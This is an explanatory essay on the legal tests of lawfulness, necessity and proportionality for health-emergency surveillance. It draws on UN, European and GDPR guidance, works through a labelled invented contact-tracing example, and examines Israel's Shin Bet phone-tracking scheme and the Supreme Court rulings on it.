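# Lawfulness, necessity and proportionality in the use of data and AI during health emergencies

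## What lawfulness, necessity and proportionality require

During an epidemic, health authorities gather information about who is ill, whom they met and where they went. Public health departments have always done this, but phone networks, smartphone apps and software that ranks people by risk now let a ministry cover a whole population, where an inspector once covered a street. The records that help officials warn someone can also show police or employers where that person sleeps.

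Human rights law and data protection law allow such collection on three conditions. Lawfulness (courts also call it legality) means that a public, sufficiently precise law gives the particular body collecting the data the power to do so. Necessity means that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim comparably well. Proportionality means that the benefit justifies the harm to people's rights.

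Whether a tool is necessary and proportionate depends on how well it works, but in an emergency an authority has to decide before anyone knows. In July 2020, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, Joseph Cannataci, told the General Assembly in *Right to privacy* (2020) that nobody yet had the evidence to judge whether privacy-intrusive measures against COVID-19 were necessary and proportionate. By December, at least 40 countries were using apps for contact tracing (finding and warning people who were near an infected person). Sekalala, Dagron and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Human Rights Impact of Increased Digital Public Health Surveillance*, still found too little evidence that the apps slowed the disease. An authority that waits for proof may miss the weeks when tracing would help most, but if it goes ahead, it may be taking data from millions of people without any benefit.

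### Where the "baseline conditions" come from

The phrase "baseline conditions" comes from *Digital tools against COVID-19* (Gasser, Ienca and colleagues, 2020), an early survey of pandemic technology. The survey used it to report the demands of civil rights organisations, data protection authorities and scholars, who had all warned that surveillance would grow and insisted that any data processing be lawful, necessary and proportionate. These conditions are much older than the pandemic, and their legal force comes from treaties and statutes, not from the phrase.

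Gasser and colleagues also sorted the tools into four types, which is useful because the conditions bear differently on each:

- Proximity and contact tracing tools log which phones came near each other and alert the owners if one of them tests positive.
- Symptom checkers collect users' own reports, suggest what to do next and give the authority a picture of the outbreak.
- Quarantine compliance tools check in real time whether people stay where officials told them to stay. Taiwan's "Electronic Fence" did this with mobile phone data.
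- Flow models measure how crowds move between areas, usually from aggregated, anonymised location data.

Other things being equal, a tool that measures only the distance between phones is less intrusive than one that enforces a quarantine, and aggregate data from phone masts is less intrusive than an individual's GPS trail. Justifying the use of aggregate data to model population movement therefore does little to justify an electronic fence that enforces quarantine.

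The joint civil society statement, abridged in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *States use digital surveillance technologies to fight pandemic*, is a good example of the demands Gasser and colleagues had in mind. The signatories called on governments not to expand digital surveillance unless they met eight conditions, the first being that it is "lawful, necessary and proportionate". Most of the other conditions turn those words into requirements an outsider can check, such as an end date, use for the pandemic only, publication of data-sharing agreements and protection against discrimination.

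Sixteen UN signatories, including the World Health Organization (WHO), accepted similar terms for their own operations in the United Nations' *Joint Statement on Data Protection and Privacy in the COVID-19 Response*. They agreed that, at a minimum, their data use should be lawful, limited in scope and time, and necessary and proportionate to specified purposes, and that it should stop when it is no longer needed. They were more confident than Cannataci about the benefits, writing of "mounting evidence" that data collection, especially digital contact tracing, can help limit the spread of the virus, but they named no study.

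### The conditions in detail, and the four-step test

In *Emergency Measures and COVID-19* (April 2020), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) told governments that a lawful restriction must appear in a national law of general application that is already in force. That law must be clear, accessible to the public and neither arbitrary nor unreasonable. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main global treaty on civil liberties, set a stricter standard for privacy in *General Comment 16* (1988). Legislation must specify in detail the circumstances in which officials may interfere with privacy, and only the authority that the law designates may decide to interfere, case by case.

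Public health statutes often fall well short of that. Cannataci quoted one from Malta that lets the health authority isolate people, close areas, seize objects and order whatever other action it considers appropriate. In his view, a state cannot rest phone surveillance on such a catch-all clause because it contains no specific safeguards, and safeguards are adequate only if the law spells them out. Legislatures write these clauses because they cannot foresee the next emergency, but on Cannataci's view a government with only a catch-all clause has to go back to parliament before it can use a new tool.

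Necessity and proportionality are harder to define, partly because lawyers divide the requirements between the two terms in different ways. OHCHR puts the search for the least intrusive option under proportionality. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a non-binding guide to the ICCPR by independent experts, treat proportionality as part of what "necessary" means. It is easier to set the terms aside and work through four questions in order, which lawyers together call the proportionality test.

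1. Aim. Does the measure pursue a legitimate and specific purpose? Under the Siracusa Principles, a health measure must specifically aim at preventing disease or injury or at caring for the sick and injured. "Fighting the pandemic" is too vague, since almost anything can count as a contribution to it.
2. Suitability. Can the measure in fact advance that aim? An app that hardly anyone installs may fail here, however well its engineers designed it.
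3. Necessity. Would something less intrusive achieve the aim comparably well? The comparison has to include old methods as well as rival technologies.
4. Balance. Does the benefit justify the harm that remains? This is proportionality in the narrow sense, and a measure can pass the first three steps and still fail it.

A measure must pass every step, so the balancing step applies only to measures that have passed the other three. The Siracusa Principles place the burden of justification on the state throughout.

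Cannataci applied much the same questions to manual contact tracing. He found it necessary because nothing else could replace it, and proportionate because a tracer asks only for what is needed to find the next infected person and does not access the patient's smartphone. In mid-July 2020, he also suggested Greece and Malta as countries that had handled the virus well without technological surveillance. Greece had a far worse wave that autumn, which is little evidence for or against phone tracking but shows how quickly such comparisons go out of date.

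In the balancing step, Gasser and colleagues also consider the other rights that a lockdown suspends, such as freedom of movement and assembly. They argue that a digital tool that intrudes on privacy should help restore these rights sooner. Privacy is then weighed against other rights, and the government has to show that the tool restores some freedom, which a tracking system does not do if the lockdown stays unchanged.

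The International Commission of Jurists' *Principles and Guidelines on Human Rights and Public Health Emergencies* (2023) gives the most direct guidance on what an authority should do when the evidence for steps two and three does not exist yet. If the science is inconclusive and the threat to life or health is serious, a state may act on precaution. It must still choose the least restrictive measure that gives an appropriate level of protection, publish its medical reasoning, keep the measure under continuous review and lift it once the review no longer supports it. For surveillance in particular, legislators should write a sunset clause (a provision that ends the power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it) into the law before anyone switches the system on.

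This makes part of the evidence test a continuing duty, because a government that starts a measure without proof must look for it in order to continue. The requirement comes from expert opinion, and its drafters openly chose a "progressive" reading of existing law, so a government could dispute the details.

### Limitation and derogation

Human rights treaties give a state two ways to restrict a right in an epidemic. A limitation is a restriction that the treaty's provision on that right permits at any time, if the state meets set conditions. A derogation is a formal, temporary suspension of part of the treaty during a public emergency.

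Both of the treaties that matter most here allow limits on the right to privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) states the conditions explicitly. A public authority may interfere with private life only in accordance with the law, and only where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed purposes, including the protection of health. Article 17 of the ICCPR prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. OHCHR's *Report of the High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2014) points out that the article has no explicit limitations clause, so the three conditions come from interpretation. In General Comment 16, the Human Rights Committee explained that an interference can comply with national law and still be arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. A later United Nations report found that human rights bodies had consistently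 read "arbitrary" and "unlawful" as pointing to legality, necessity and proportionality.

Derogation is a bigger step, which Article 4 of the ICCPR and Article 15 of the ECHR reserve for a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Even then, the state may take only the measures that the situation strictly requires. It must notify the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General under the ICCPR or the Secretary General of the Council of Europe under the ECHR. The ICCPR also requires the state to officially proclaim the emergency. Both treaties prohibit derogation from some rights, such as the prohibition of torture, but allow it from the right to privacy.

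A valid derogation temporarily reduces a state's obligation, so a measure that would otherwise violate Article 8 can be lawful. Under a limitation, by contrast, the right applies in full, and the state has to show that its measure fits within the exceptions. The three conditions still apply under a derogation, but in a different form. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the judges still consider whether the measure was lawful and proportionate, whether ordinary laws would have sufficed, whether safeguards existed and whether the government kept the need under review. However, they leave national authorities a wide margin in judging both the emergency and the response to it.

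The Court often does not reach the derogation, because it first examines whether the measure complies with the ordinary article and considers the derogation only if it does not. Under the Siracusa Principles, a derogating measure is not strictly required if ordinary limitations would be adequate. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Statement on derogations from the Covenant in connection with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) applied the same idea, telling states not to derogate where they could reach their health goals by limiting rights, including privacy. The Committee also complained that several states had taken drastic emergency measures without notifying anyone. The one clear advantage of derogation for the public is that the government has to declare what it is suspending and why.

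Few European governments derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights over COVID-19. The Council of Europe's *Informal Chronology of Derogations under Article 15 of the Convention* (2022) lists ten states that gave notice of derogations in the spring of 2020. Five (Albania, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia and North Macedonia) named Article 8, and four named no article. Latvia withdrew its derogation from Article 8 in June 2020, while Georgia kept renewing its derogation until at least the start of 2022. The other Council of Europe members, more than thirty in all, left Article 8 fully in force, so their tracing apps and phone-data schemes had to pass the ordinary test.

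Under the Strasbourg case law, a state need not wait for disaster to strike before it derogates. The judges normally assess a derogation on the circumstances at the time, though they may also consider later information. They accept that a state cannot attach every safeguard on the first day, and they apply the test more strictly as the emergency fades. The Siracusa Principles are stricter about acting early. They require an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and mere apprehension of a potential danger is not enough. The two standards could easily lead to different conclusions about a new virus whose fatality rate nobody knows. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Global Health & Human Rights* describes the Siracusa Principles as widely recognised but inadequate for public health emergencies, and the jurists' 2023 text is partly an attempt to fill the gap.

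### Data protection rules in an epidemic

Human rights treaties bind states in general terms. Data protection law regulates each operation on personal data, including those by companies, and it applies in an epidemic as at any other time. In the European Union the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained twice in the spring of 2020 how it read the rules. (The EU has since written clauses specifically for emergencies, but the Board had to work with general law.)

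The first text, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement on the processing of personal data* (19 March 2020), states that data protection rules "do not hinder" measures against the pandemic. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Health data needs a further justification under Article 9, which otherwise prohibits its use. Article 9(2)(i) permits processing that is necessary for reasons of public interest in public health, on the basis of EU or national law. Recital 46, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, mentions epidemics in connection with protecting people's vital interests. A health authority acting within its legal mandate therefore does not need to ask each patient for consent.

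The second text, the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020), came a month later and dealt with the tools themselves. The Board distinguished between an app being voluntary and its legal basis being consent, which people tend to confuse. It wanted contact tracing apps to be voluntary, with no disadvantage for anyone who declined. But it considered Article 6(1)(e), a task in the public interest, the most suitable legal basis for a public authority's app, and Article 6(3) requires EU or national law to lay down that basis. The law should name the body in charge, specify the purpose, restrict further use and, as soon as practicable, include criteria for dismantling the app.

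Article 5 sets out principles for handling data once someone has it. Purpose limitation means that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. The Board wanted purposes specific enough to rule out commercial use and law enforcement. Data minimisation means that an authority may collect and keep only the data the purpose requires, and the Board concluded that contact tracing apps should record proximity, not location. Storage limitation meant, as a general rule, erasing or anonymising personal data when the crisis ended. The Board also called for an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them, before anyone deployed such an app.

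Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national law restrict some of these duties, along with certain rights, to safeguard important public objectives such as public health, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. This wording is close to that of Article 8 of the ECHR, so the proportionality test applies to the restriction as well as to the data use itself.

Phone companies' location data falls under a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive. An operator can ordinarily share it only if it is anonymous or the user consents. Article 15 lets a member state legislate an exception that is necessary, appropriate and proportionate for purposes that include public security, a term that does not obviously cover health. The European Data Protection Board (2020) said in a note to its 16 March statement that safeguarding public health "may fall under" the exception for national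 or public security, and a great deal of phone tracking would have to rely on that tentative reading.

The Board wanted authorities to try anonymous data first and to choose the least intrusive solution that serves the specific purpose. Location data is difficult to anonymise, though, because people's movements are distinctive. The April guidelines warn that nobody can fully anonymise one person's trail over a significant period, even after blurring the coordinates.

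In March the Board accepted that tracking individuals could be proportionate in exceptional circumstances, under enhanced scrutiny, if anonymous data was not enough. In April it wrote that only voluntary use could legitimise systematic, large-scale monitoring of people's locations or contacts. The two statements are in tension. Perhaps the March statement was about special legislation under Article 15 and the April one was about apps, but a government that wanted to track phones without consent could cite the March statement, and its opponents could cite the one from April.

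### A worked example

This case and its figures are invented. A new respiratory virus has reached a large city, and the health ministry is considering two ways of finding infected contacts. Option A would pull location records for 100,000 phones from the network operators and find 400 infected contacts. Option B would use 5,000 records from patient interviews and an opt-in app and find 350 infected contacts.

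The first requirement is lawfulness. For Option B, the ministry can probably use its ordinary tracing powers, together with a public law basis for the app. For Option A, it needs a statute that specifically allows it to obtain phone location data, and in the EU that statute must satisfy Article 15 of the ePrivacy Directive. The Human Rights Committee's insistence on case-by-case decisions is another obstacle to Option A, because the ministry could not make 100,000 individual decisions quickly.

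Both options pursue a legitimate aim, and both are suitable because each finds infected people. It is less clear whether Option A is necessary, since Option B finds seven-eighths as many contacts with one-twentieth of the records. Whether Option B works "comparably well" depends on the test. Cannataci would have the ministry consider whether another method could have avoided deaths to the same extent or better. On that wording, Option B falls short if the 50 contacts it misses lead to deaths, and Option A remains necessary. Under the Siracusa Principles, the state may use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires, so the answer depends on how the ministry has defined its purpose. If it must find 300 contacts to make the outbreak shrink, Option B is enough and Option A is unnecessary, but if it must find 375, only Option A is enough. If the stated purpose is to find every infected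 contact possible, the more intrusive option will nearly always be judged necessary, which is a good reason to be suspicious of purposes defined that way.

The ministry may also have an Option C, which is to hire more interviewers and perhaps find 390 contacts without using the phone records. A court that compared only the two plans the minister was considering would miss it.

If Option A passes the necessity test, the ministry must still show that its extra benefit is worth the extra intrusion. Option B would find 350 contacts, so the relevant comparison is between the records and contacts that Option A adds. It would use 95,000 more records to find 50 more people, or 1,900 records for each additional contact. The averages, 250 records per contact for Option A and about 14 for Option B, don't show this.

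Whether that is too many depends on the disease. Suppose each of the 50, if not warned, starts a chain of five further infections, making 250 in all. Option A then prevents two or three deaths if the virus kills one in a hundred of those infected, but 125 if it kills half, and most people would find the 95,000 records easier to accept in the second case. The contents of the records also matter. A fortnight of someone's movements reveals much more than a name and phone number from an interview, and the harm grows if the police can see the data or the ministry keeps it for years. It also matters who the missing 50 are. If they are mostly people without smartphones, Option B's less intrusive method leaves a particular group unprotected. Gasser and colleagues noted that two-thirds of the world's population had no smartphone in 2019.

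The example supplies the results in advance, but a real ministry would have only forecasts. If it expected Option A to find between 300 and 450 contacts and Option B between 280 and 420, it could not honestly say that Option A was better, and the argument for taking the other 95,000 records would rest on a difference that might not exist. Under the precautionary approach, it could perhaps still start with Option A in a grave enough emergency. It would then have to count the contacts each method found, and stop using Option A if it found no more than Option B.

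### What algorithms add

So far the example has included only the infected people each option finds. Software also flags people who are not infected, and these mistakes affect every step of the test. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 phone owners are infected. The ministry's program correctly flags 80 per cent of them, the 400 in the example, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The ministry may therefore tell 4,975 uninfected people to stay at home, and only about 7 per cent of the program's alerts are correct.

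The figure also moves with the epidemic, even if nobody touches the program:

| Infected people among 100,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 500 | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | about 5,000 | under 1% |

At the peak, nearly half of the people who receive an alert are infected. When the outbreak has almost ended, more than 99 in 100 are not, and the ministry is confining about 5,000 people to find 40 infections. The same program with the same error rates could therefore pass the balancing step in March and fail it in June. In practice, the error rates would change too. If a new variant spreads over longer distances, or people start wearing masks, a program tuned on the earlier pattern will misjudge which encounters were dangerous. An impact assessment completed before launch therefore cannot establish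 that the program will remain proportionate for as long as it runs.

Errors also complicate the other steps. At the suitability step, a detection rate means little unless the number of false alarms is also known. At the necessity step, interviewers may have an advantage that a count of records does not show, because they can ask about the circumstances of a contact. The European Data Protection Board gave the example of a cashier with protective equipment. An app may register the cashier as a close contact of every customer, whereas a human tracer would rule the cashier out.

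Lawfulness becomes less certain when software determines who must isolate. If an engineer changes the definition of a contact from fifteen minutes of proximity to five, many more people may have to isolate even though the statute has not changed. A law that authorises "automated contact tracing" but leaves the threshold to the software team hardly meets the Human Rights Committee's requirement that legislation specify the precise circumstances in which interference with privacy is permitted.

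In General Comment 16 the Committee held that people should be able to find out what data about them is on file and have errors corrected. This works for a wrong address but works badly for an inference made by software, such as "high risk of infection", which the person has no independent way to check. Someone who receives an exposure alert often cannot learn when or where the encounter took place, since that might identify the patient.

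The Board accepted that false positives will always occur and called the ability to correct data or results "a necessity", but only where the app's design makes correction technically feasible. Privacy and accuracy can conflict here. The Board thought that decentralised apps, which match contacts on users' phones, were generally more in line with data minimisation than centralised apps, which match them on an authority's server. But decentralised apps also give officials less information to investigate a mistaken alert.

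The Board's remedy was public source code, algorithms that independent experts can audit and regularly review, and strict supervision by qualified staff. An audit can establish how often a program is wrong, but not whether a particular person's alert was an error. For that, the Board relied on human tracers. It said that apps could support tracers' work but not replace it, and that advice on what to do next should not come from automated processing alone.

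## Israel: phone tracking by the security service

In March 2020 the Israeli government began using a counter-terrorism phone-tracking system on the whole population to find people who might have caught COVID-19. The Israel Security Agency, the domestic security service better known as the Shin Bet, ran the system, which became known in Israel as "the Tool". Nobody could opt out. The Supreme Court ruled on it in April 2020, when nobody knew how well it worked, and again in March 2021, when the judges had a year of figures on its performance.

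### How the tool worked

The Shin Bet could start tracking phones within days because it already had direct access to Israel's mobile networks, as Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz (2020) explain in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies*. The Supreme Court of Israel described the procedure in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020). When someone tested positive, the Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet the patient's name, identity number, mobile number and date of diagnosis, and the patient got a text message saying so. The Shin Bet retraced the patient's movements over the 14 days before the diagnosis and looked for people who had been close by for more than 15 minutes. It gave the ministry each contact's name, identity number, phone number and date of birth, with the date and place of the encounter. The ministry then texted the contacts and told them to isolate at home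 for 14 days.

The service could use what the government's decision called "technological information". The definition, quoted in the Library of Congress's *Israel Security Agency's Involvement in COVID-19 Tracing Scrutinized* (2020), covers identification, location and communication data but excludes the content of conversations. "Close" meant within two metres, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, an audit of the scheme's first months. Phone location data is too imprecise to measure two metres reliably, especially indoors, and this caused many of the tool's mistakes.

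The ministry had looked at other options. It first interviewed each patient, but concluded that this was impractical once cases multiplied. Comparing technologies, it found those of private companies inadequate and judged the police, who could also get phone data, much less capable than the Shin Bet. According to Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, the government held back on hiring interviewers and expanding testing even after the first lockdown ended, because it had the Shin Bet's tracking.

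### The legal basis in spring 2020

The government first authorised the tracking through emergency regulations, which it published on 17 March without a vote in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The newly elected Knesset had not yet formed its committees, so nobody was supervising the scheme. Two days later the judges issued an interim order, also in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020). The government had to stop using the tool at noon on 24 March unless the Knesset had set up the relevant committees by then. In the meantime, it could use the tool only to find people who had been near confirmed patients.

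The Knesset formed the committees on the day of the deadline, and the government replaced the regulations with a decision under section 7(b)(6) of the law that governs the Shin Bet. That section lets ministers, with the consent of a Knesset subcommittee, give the service work in "another area" to protect "essential national security interests of the State". A second decision, on 31 March, extended the tracking power to 30 April. Civil rights groups, a lawyer acting for himself and the journalists' union asked the Supreme Court of Israel to stop the scheme. Most of them argued that a disease was not a matter for a security service.

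Esther Hayut, the Court's president, examined how legislators had drafted the clause. The original 1998 bill referred to "essential interests of the state", and several Knesset members feared that a government could use this phrase to involve the service in civilian life. They narrowed it to national security. A deputy attorney general told them that the new wording would still cover, for example, an enemy state flooding Israel with counterfeit money. Hayut concluded that the clause covered only slightly more than security in the ordinary sense. In her reading, it required a severe and imminent danger to the country's people or its system of government, and "imminent" meant there was no time to develop a more suitable response. She found that the epidemic had met this test in March.

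The second problem was that Israeli courts presume that parliament keeps for itself the general policy decisions that affect basic rights, unless a statute explicitly hands them to ministers. A vague phrase about national security did not explicitly authorise tracking sick people's phones. Hayut reasoned that urgency affects how explicit the authority has to be. The vague clause was enough in late March, when health officials were saying that every hour counted. By late April, the Knesset had had several weeks in which it could have held a proper debate, and the government could no longer say that it had been unable to ask. To continue the tracking after 30 April, ministers needed primary legislation (a statute passed by parliament), which Hayut thought should be temporary. She allowed a few extra weeks if a bill was on its way.

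Lawfulness therefore depends partly on timing. Cannataci, the UN rapporteur, would not let a state base phone surveillance on a catch-all clause at all, whereas Hayut would allow it for as long as parliament could not realistically act. Her position is more workable in the first weeks of an outbreak, and it explains why reliance on the clause must end. But it also gives governments considerable leeway in practice. The tool ran for nearly three months, from mid-March until early June, on the authority of ministers and a subcommittee, and the Court never set how many weeks a government could rely on urgency.

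Hayut gave a good example of how a full debate can change a policy. The government had also made regulations letting the police use phone locations to check whether people were isolating at home. It turned these into a bill, which passed its first reading. A Knesset committee then held four long meetings with privacy experts, doctors and civil society groups, who raised so many reservations that the government asked the committee not to proceed and let the police power lapse on 22 April.

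### Melcer and the precautionary principle

Hayut did not decide whether the tracking was proportionate, because its legal basis was about to expire. Her deputy, Hanan Melcer, decided the question using the precautionary principle. As he stated it in the Supreme Court of Israel's first ruling, the authorities may act to prevent an enormous harm that would be widespread and irreversible, even if it is improbable and there is no scientific proof that it will happen.

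Melcer applied this at the balancing step of the proportionality test. It helps the government a great deal there, because the deaths that a measure might prevent count in the measure's favour before anyone has shown that it prevents them. He held that the scheme was proportionate until 30 April because no alternative was available yet and because Jewish law teaches that whoever saves a single life saves an entire world.

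An argument like this could justify almost anything in a new epidemic, so Melcer attached conditions. Parliament had to supervise even in an emergency, the government had to look for less intrusive ways to reach the same goal, and everyone had to guard against the measure expanding or continuing after the reason for it had ended. He also wanted any future statute to bar the use of the data in criminal investigations and trials. Three years later, the International Commission of Jurists attached similar conditions to precaution.

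The argument still has a gap, because the principle deals with uncertainty about the disease, and the government was also uncertain whether the tool would work. A virus that might kill thousands is a reason to try something, but it does not make an untested tracking system more likely to work. In March 2020 the two kinds of uncertainty were easy to confuse because nobody had data on either.

In the second case, Melcer held that the principle still justified the Knesset in passing a law, but that ministers had not used the law with the restraint the principle demands. His colleague Isaac Amit challenged the argument based on saving a single life, though he did not attribute it to Melcer. Amit wrote that every person is a whole world, but he found it hard to accept that the tracking could be justified just by pointing to one person it had saved.

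### The disagreement over journalists

The journalists' union argued that sources would stop talking to reporters if the security service could retrace a reporter's movements over the previous two weeks. The two senior judges at the Supreme Court of Israel agreed to an exception for the roughly 5,000 people with press credentials. A journalist who tested positive could refuse to let the ministry pass on their details, and would then have 24 hours to ask a court to block the transfer. In the meantime, an interviewer would question the journalist, who had to sign an undertaking to warn any sources they had met in the previous 14 days.

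Noam Sohlberg, the third judge, dissented on this point. He thought the exception harmed the interests of people who had no say in it, because anyone who had been near the infected journalist needed to hear about it as soon as possible, for their own health and their family's, and the majority made them wait. He also argued that the danger to sources was tiny. Most conversations with sources take place by phone, and the tool recorded only physical meetings. Software did the matching, and as a rule an employee opened a file only if someone disputed an isolation message or the file came up in a random check. A source would be exposed only if an employee opened that particular file and recognised the journalist's name. Sohlberg preferred the government's compromise, under which an interviewer would question the journalist and the Shin Bet would also run its check, without showing anyone the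 results.

Sohlberg's argument is strongest for strangers who were near the journalist. Melcer replied that the source's health was safe because the journalist had to pass on the warning, but a journalist cannot warn someone who sat behind them on a bus. Hayut used one of Sohlberg's own facts against him, arguing that if most contact with sources is by phone, few journalists will need the exception and it will do very little harm to public health.

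The dissent is weaker on deterrence. The union complained that sources would be afraid, and a source who sees that the security service can track a reporter cannot know how rarely its staff open the files. Sohlberg showed that exposure was unlikely, but that does not help much if sources have already stopped calling reporters out of fear.

### The statute of July 2020

After the April ruling, the government needed legislation from the Knesset to continue the phone tracking. Cases had fallen by early June, so ministers shelved the bill, and the authorisation lapsed on 10 June. The Supreme Court of Israel's second ruling, *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021), cited in English as HCJ 6732/20, describes what happened next. Infections rose again in late June, the Knesset passed a three-week stopgap law, and on 20 July it adopted the full statute by 48 votes to 23.

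The statute allowed the Shin Bet to help only while a government declaration was in force, and each declaration could last up to 21 days. Before each one, ministers had to be satisfied that there was an immediate and real need and that no suitable alternative existed. A team of ministers had to weigh the benefit against the harm to privacy after receiving a written opinion from the state's privacy regulator. The ministry could ask for help only if there had been more than 200 new patients that day or the day before.

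A Knesset committee could reject or shorten any declaration. However, a declaration it did not discuss counted as approved, and only every second one needed a vote. People who received an isolation message could object and get an answer within 24 hours, but had to stay in isolation until then. The ministry had to offer and promote a voluntary app. The statute was to expire after six months, on 20 January 2021.

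The statute also set rules for deleting the data, so its text met most of the usual requirements. The government then issued 12 consecutive declarations, and the tracking continued without a break.

### How many cases the tool found

The State Comptroller of Israel, the state's auditor, examined the figures up to 3 August 2020. By then the Health Ministry had sent the Shin Bet the details of 62,219 patients. The service checked the contacts of 43,250 of them and located 499,577 people, of whom 17,719 tested positive. These positive cases equalled 28.5 per cent of the number of patients the ministry had sent, a substantial contribution. The ministry therefore told about 28 people to isolate for every one who tested positive.

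According to the auditor, 3.5 per cent of the contacts located by the tool tested positive, and the Shin Bet said that the share later rose to 4.6 per cent. Among contacts whom patients named in interviews, the share was about 24 per cent. This comparison somewhat understates the tool's performance, because interviews identify family members, who are very likely to be infected and can be found without a security service. When the ministry adjusted for relatives and duplicates, the tool's rate in its second period was 7.3 per cent. The Shin Bet estimated that it had located 40 to 60 per cent of the patients infected outside their family. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz report that only about a fifth of the people who received an isolation text had been tested, so the count must have missed some infected contacts.

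The number of cases that the tool found and interviewers did not is important for the necessity step. Using Health Ministry data, Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz put it at 25,432 of the 96,760 cases between July and early September 2020, or 26 per cent. To find these cases, the ministry quarantined 486,622 people identified only by the tool, compared with 226,027 identified only by interviewers.

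Even the 26 per cent figure is doubtful. In October 2020 the ministry told the Knesset committee that the tool alone accounted for about a quarter of patients. The committee analysed the ministry's reports itself and found discrepancies. The ministry then changed how it matched its records, and the figure for October came out at 10.57 per cent, falling to 6.17 per cent by early December. In the second ruling of the Supreme Court of Israel, Amit wrote that the ministry had apparently been presenting wrong figures for months. He attributed the fall after October to better interviewing. Reuters (2021) gives a similar figure from the Intelligence Ministry, 7 per cent of detections as of December. Nobody seems to have recalculated the summer figures, so the tool's contribution when it mattered most remains uncertain.

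Phone tracking and interviews together missed more than half of the people known to be infected. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021) found that 48 per cent of the 598,207 people who had tested positive by late January 2021 had previously been identified as someone's contact by either method.

### What the 40 per cent measures

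The best-known figure about the tool is that about 40 per cent of its isolation messages were unjustified. *Tracking Citizens* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), Tamar Hostovsky Brandes's account of the second ruling, says that this share of "the messages received" proved unjustified "upon examination", which could mean 40 per cent of all messages or only of those that officials examined. Her example is people on different floors of the same building whom the tool had marked as close contacts.

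Hayut's figures make it much more likely that the ministry withdrew 40 per cent of all isolation messages after recipients complained, rather than 40 per cent of the messages that officials reviewed. She recorded that more than half of the recipients had objected and that the ministry had accepted about two-thirds of the objections. If half had objected, the ministry would have cancelled a third of all messages, and if 60 per cent had, it would have cancelled 40 per cent. Among the messages that officials reviewed, the share would be about 67 per cent.

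This rate could overstate or understate the true error rate. Some people who received a wrong message never objected, perhaps because they did not know how or were happy to stay at home. Some people whose appeals succeeded may really have been close to a patient, since officials had a day to decide and often had little more to go on than the person's own account. The rate also changed over time. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz inferred a false positive rate of 17 to 24 per cent from accepted appeals in the figures published in early July 2020. The Jerusalem Post reported that, at a hearing in January 2021, Amit spoke of around 400,000 people in unnecessary quarantine.

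These figures exclude people who had been near a patient but did not catch the virus. The tool was meant to detect contact, so the messages sent to them were correct. If they are included, more than 95 per cent of the people the tool located never tested positive. Defenders of the tool will naturally talk about contacts and opponents about infections, which give very different error rates.

### The ruling of March 2021

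The Association for Civil Rights in Israel and three other groups challenged the statute in September 2020. While the case was pending, the Knesset failed to pass a budget and dissolved on 23 December. Under one of Israel's constitutional laws, a statute due to expire around an election stays in force until three months into the next Knesset's term. This extended the tracking statute by almost six months, to 6 July 2021, without a vote. Legislators had deliberately left out a way to extend it so that the government would have to introduce a new bill. The attorney general and the Knesset committee urged ministers to introduce one anyway, but the ministers decided that they could not pass legislation during an election campaign.

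On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court of Israel upheld the statute but restricted its use. The vote was six to one, according to *Surveillance Technology against COVID19*, a summary by Israel's mission in Geneva. Hayut reasoned that the statute was only a framework that required ministers to consider need, alternatives, benefit and privacy each time. If they did so honestly, the result could be proportionate. She found the extension valid too, but reasoned that it had weakened the statute's democratic backing, leaving ministers less discretion. The court still had to review how ministers had used the power.

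Ministers had never said what would lead them to stop the tracking. They had a lot of data before each decision but no measurable criteria, and Hayut could not tell from their decisions which figures mattered or how much. Almost every factor that the statute required them to consider had changed. The number of interviewers had grown from about 1,000 to 3,000. By February, some 3.6 million people had received a first vaccine dose, and people with a vaccination certificate no longer had to isolate after contact with a patient. The tool's contribution had also dropped. Yet the twelfth declaration covered every patient in the country, as the first had.

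From 22 October onwards, every opinion from the privacy regulator recommended ending the blanket use of phone tracking. In December the Shin Bet itself proposed a graduated scheme. It would normally track only patients who named an implausible number of contacts. At 3,000 new cases a day it would also track patients whom interviewers had not reached within 24 hours, and above 4,000 it would track all patients. Ministers had these proposals but continued the blanket tracking.

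They had also neglected the alternatives that the statute required them to develop. The state had told the Court in October that it planned to add 900 interviewers, but it did not and could not explain why. The voluntary app, HaMagen, stayed at about a million installations, short of the target of 1.68 million. Another judge, Daphne Barak-Erez, called its failure a self-fulfilling prophecy. Few people will install a tracing app if they know that the security service is tracing them regardless.

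Verfassungsblog summarizes the ruling as finding the renewals neither reasonable nor proportionate. Hayut was more cautious, writing of weighty doubts about both and saying that without criteria the Court could hardly carry out even a limited review. This approach is useful when a government keeps its reasons vague, because judges can fault the vagueness itself without deciding how many infections justify how much tracking.

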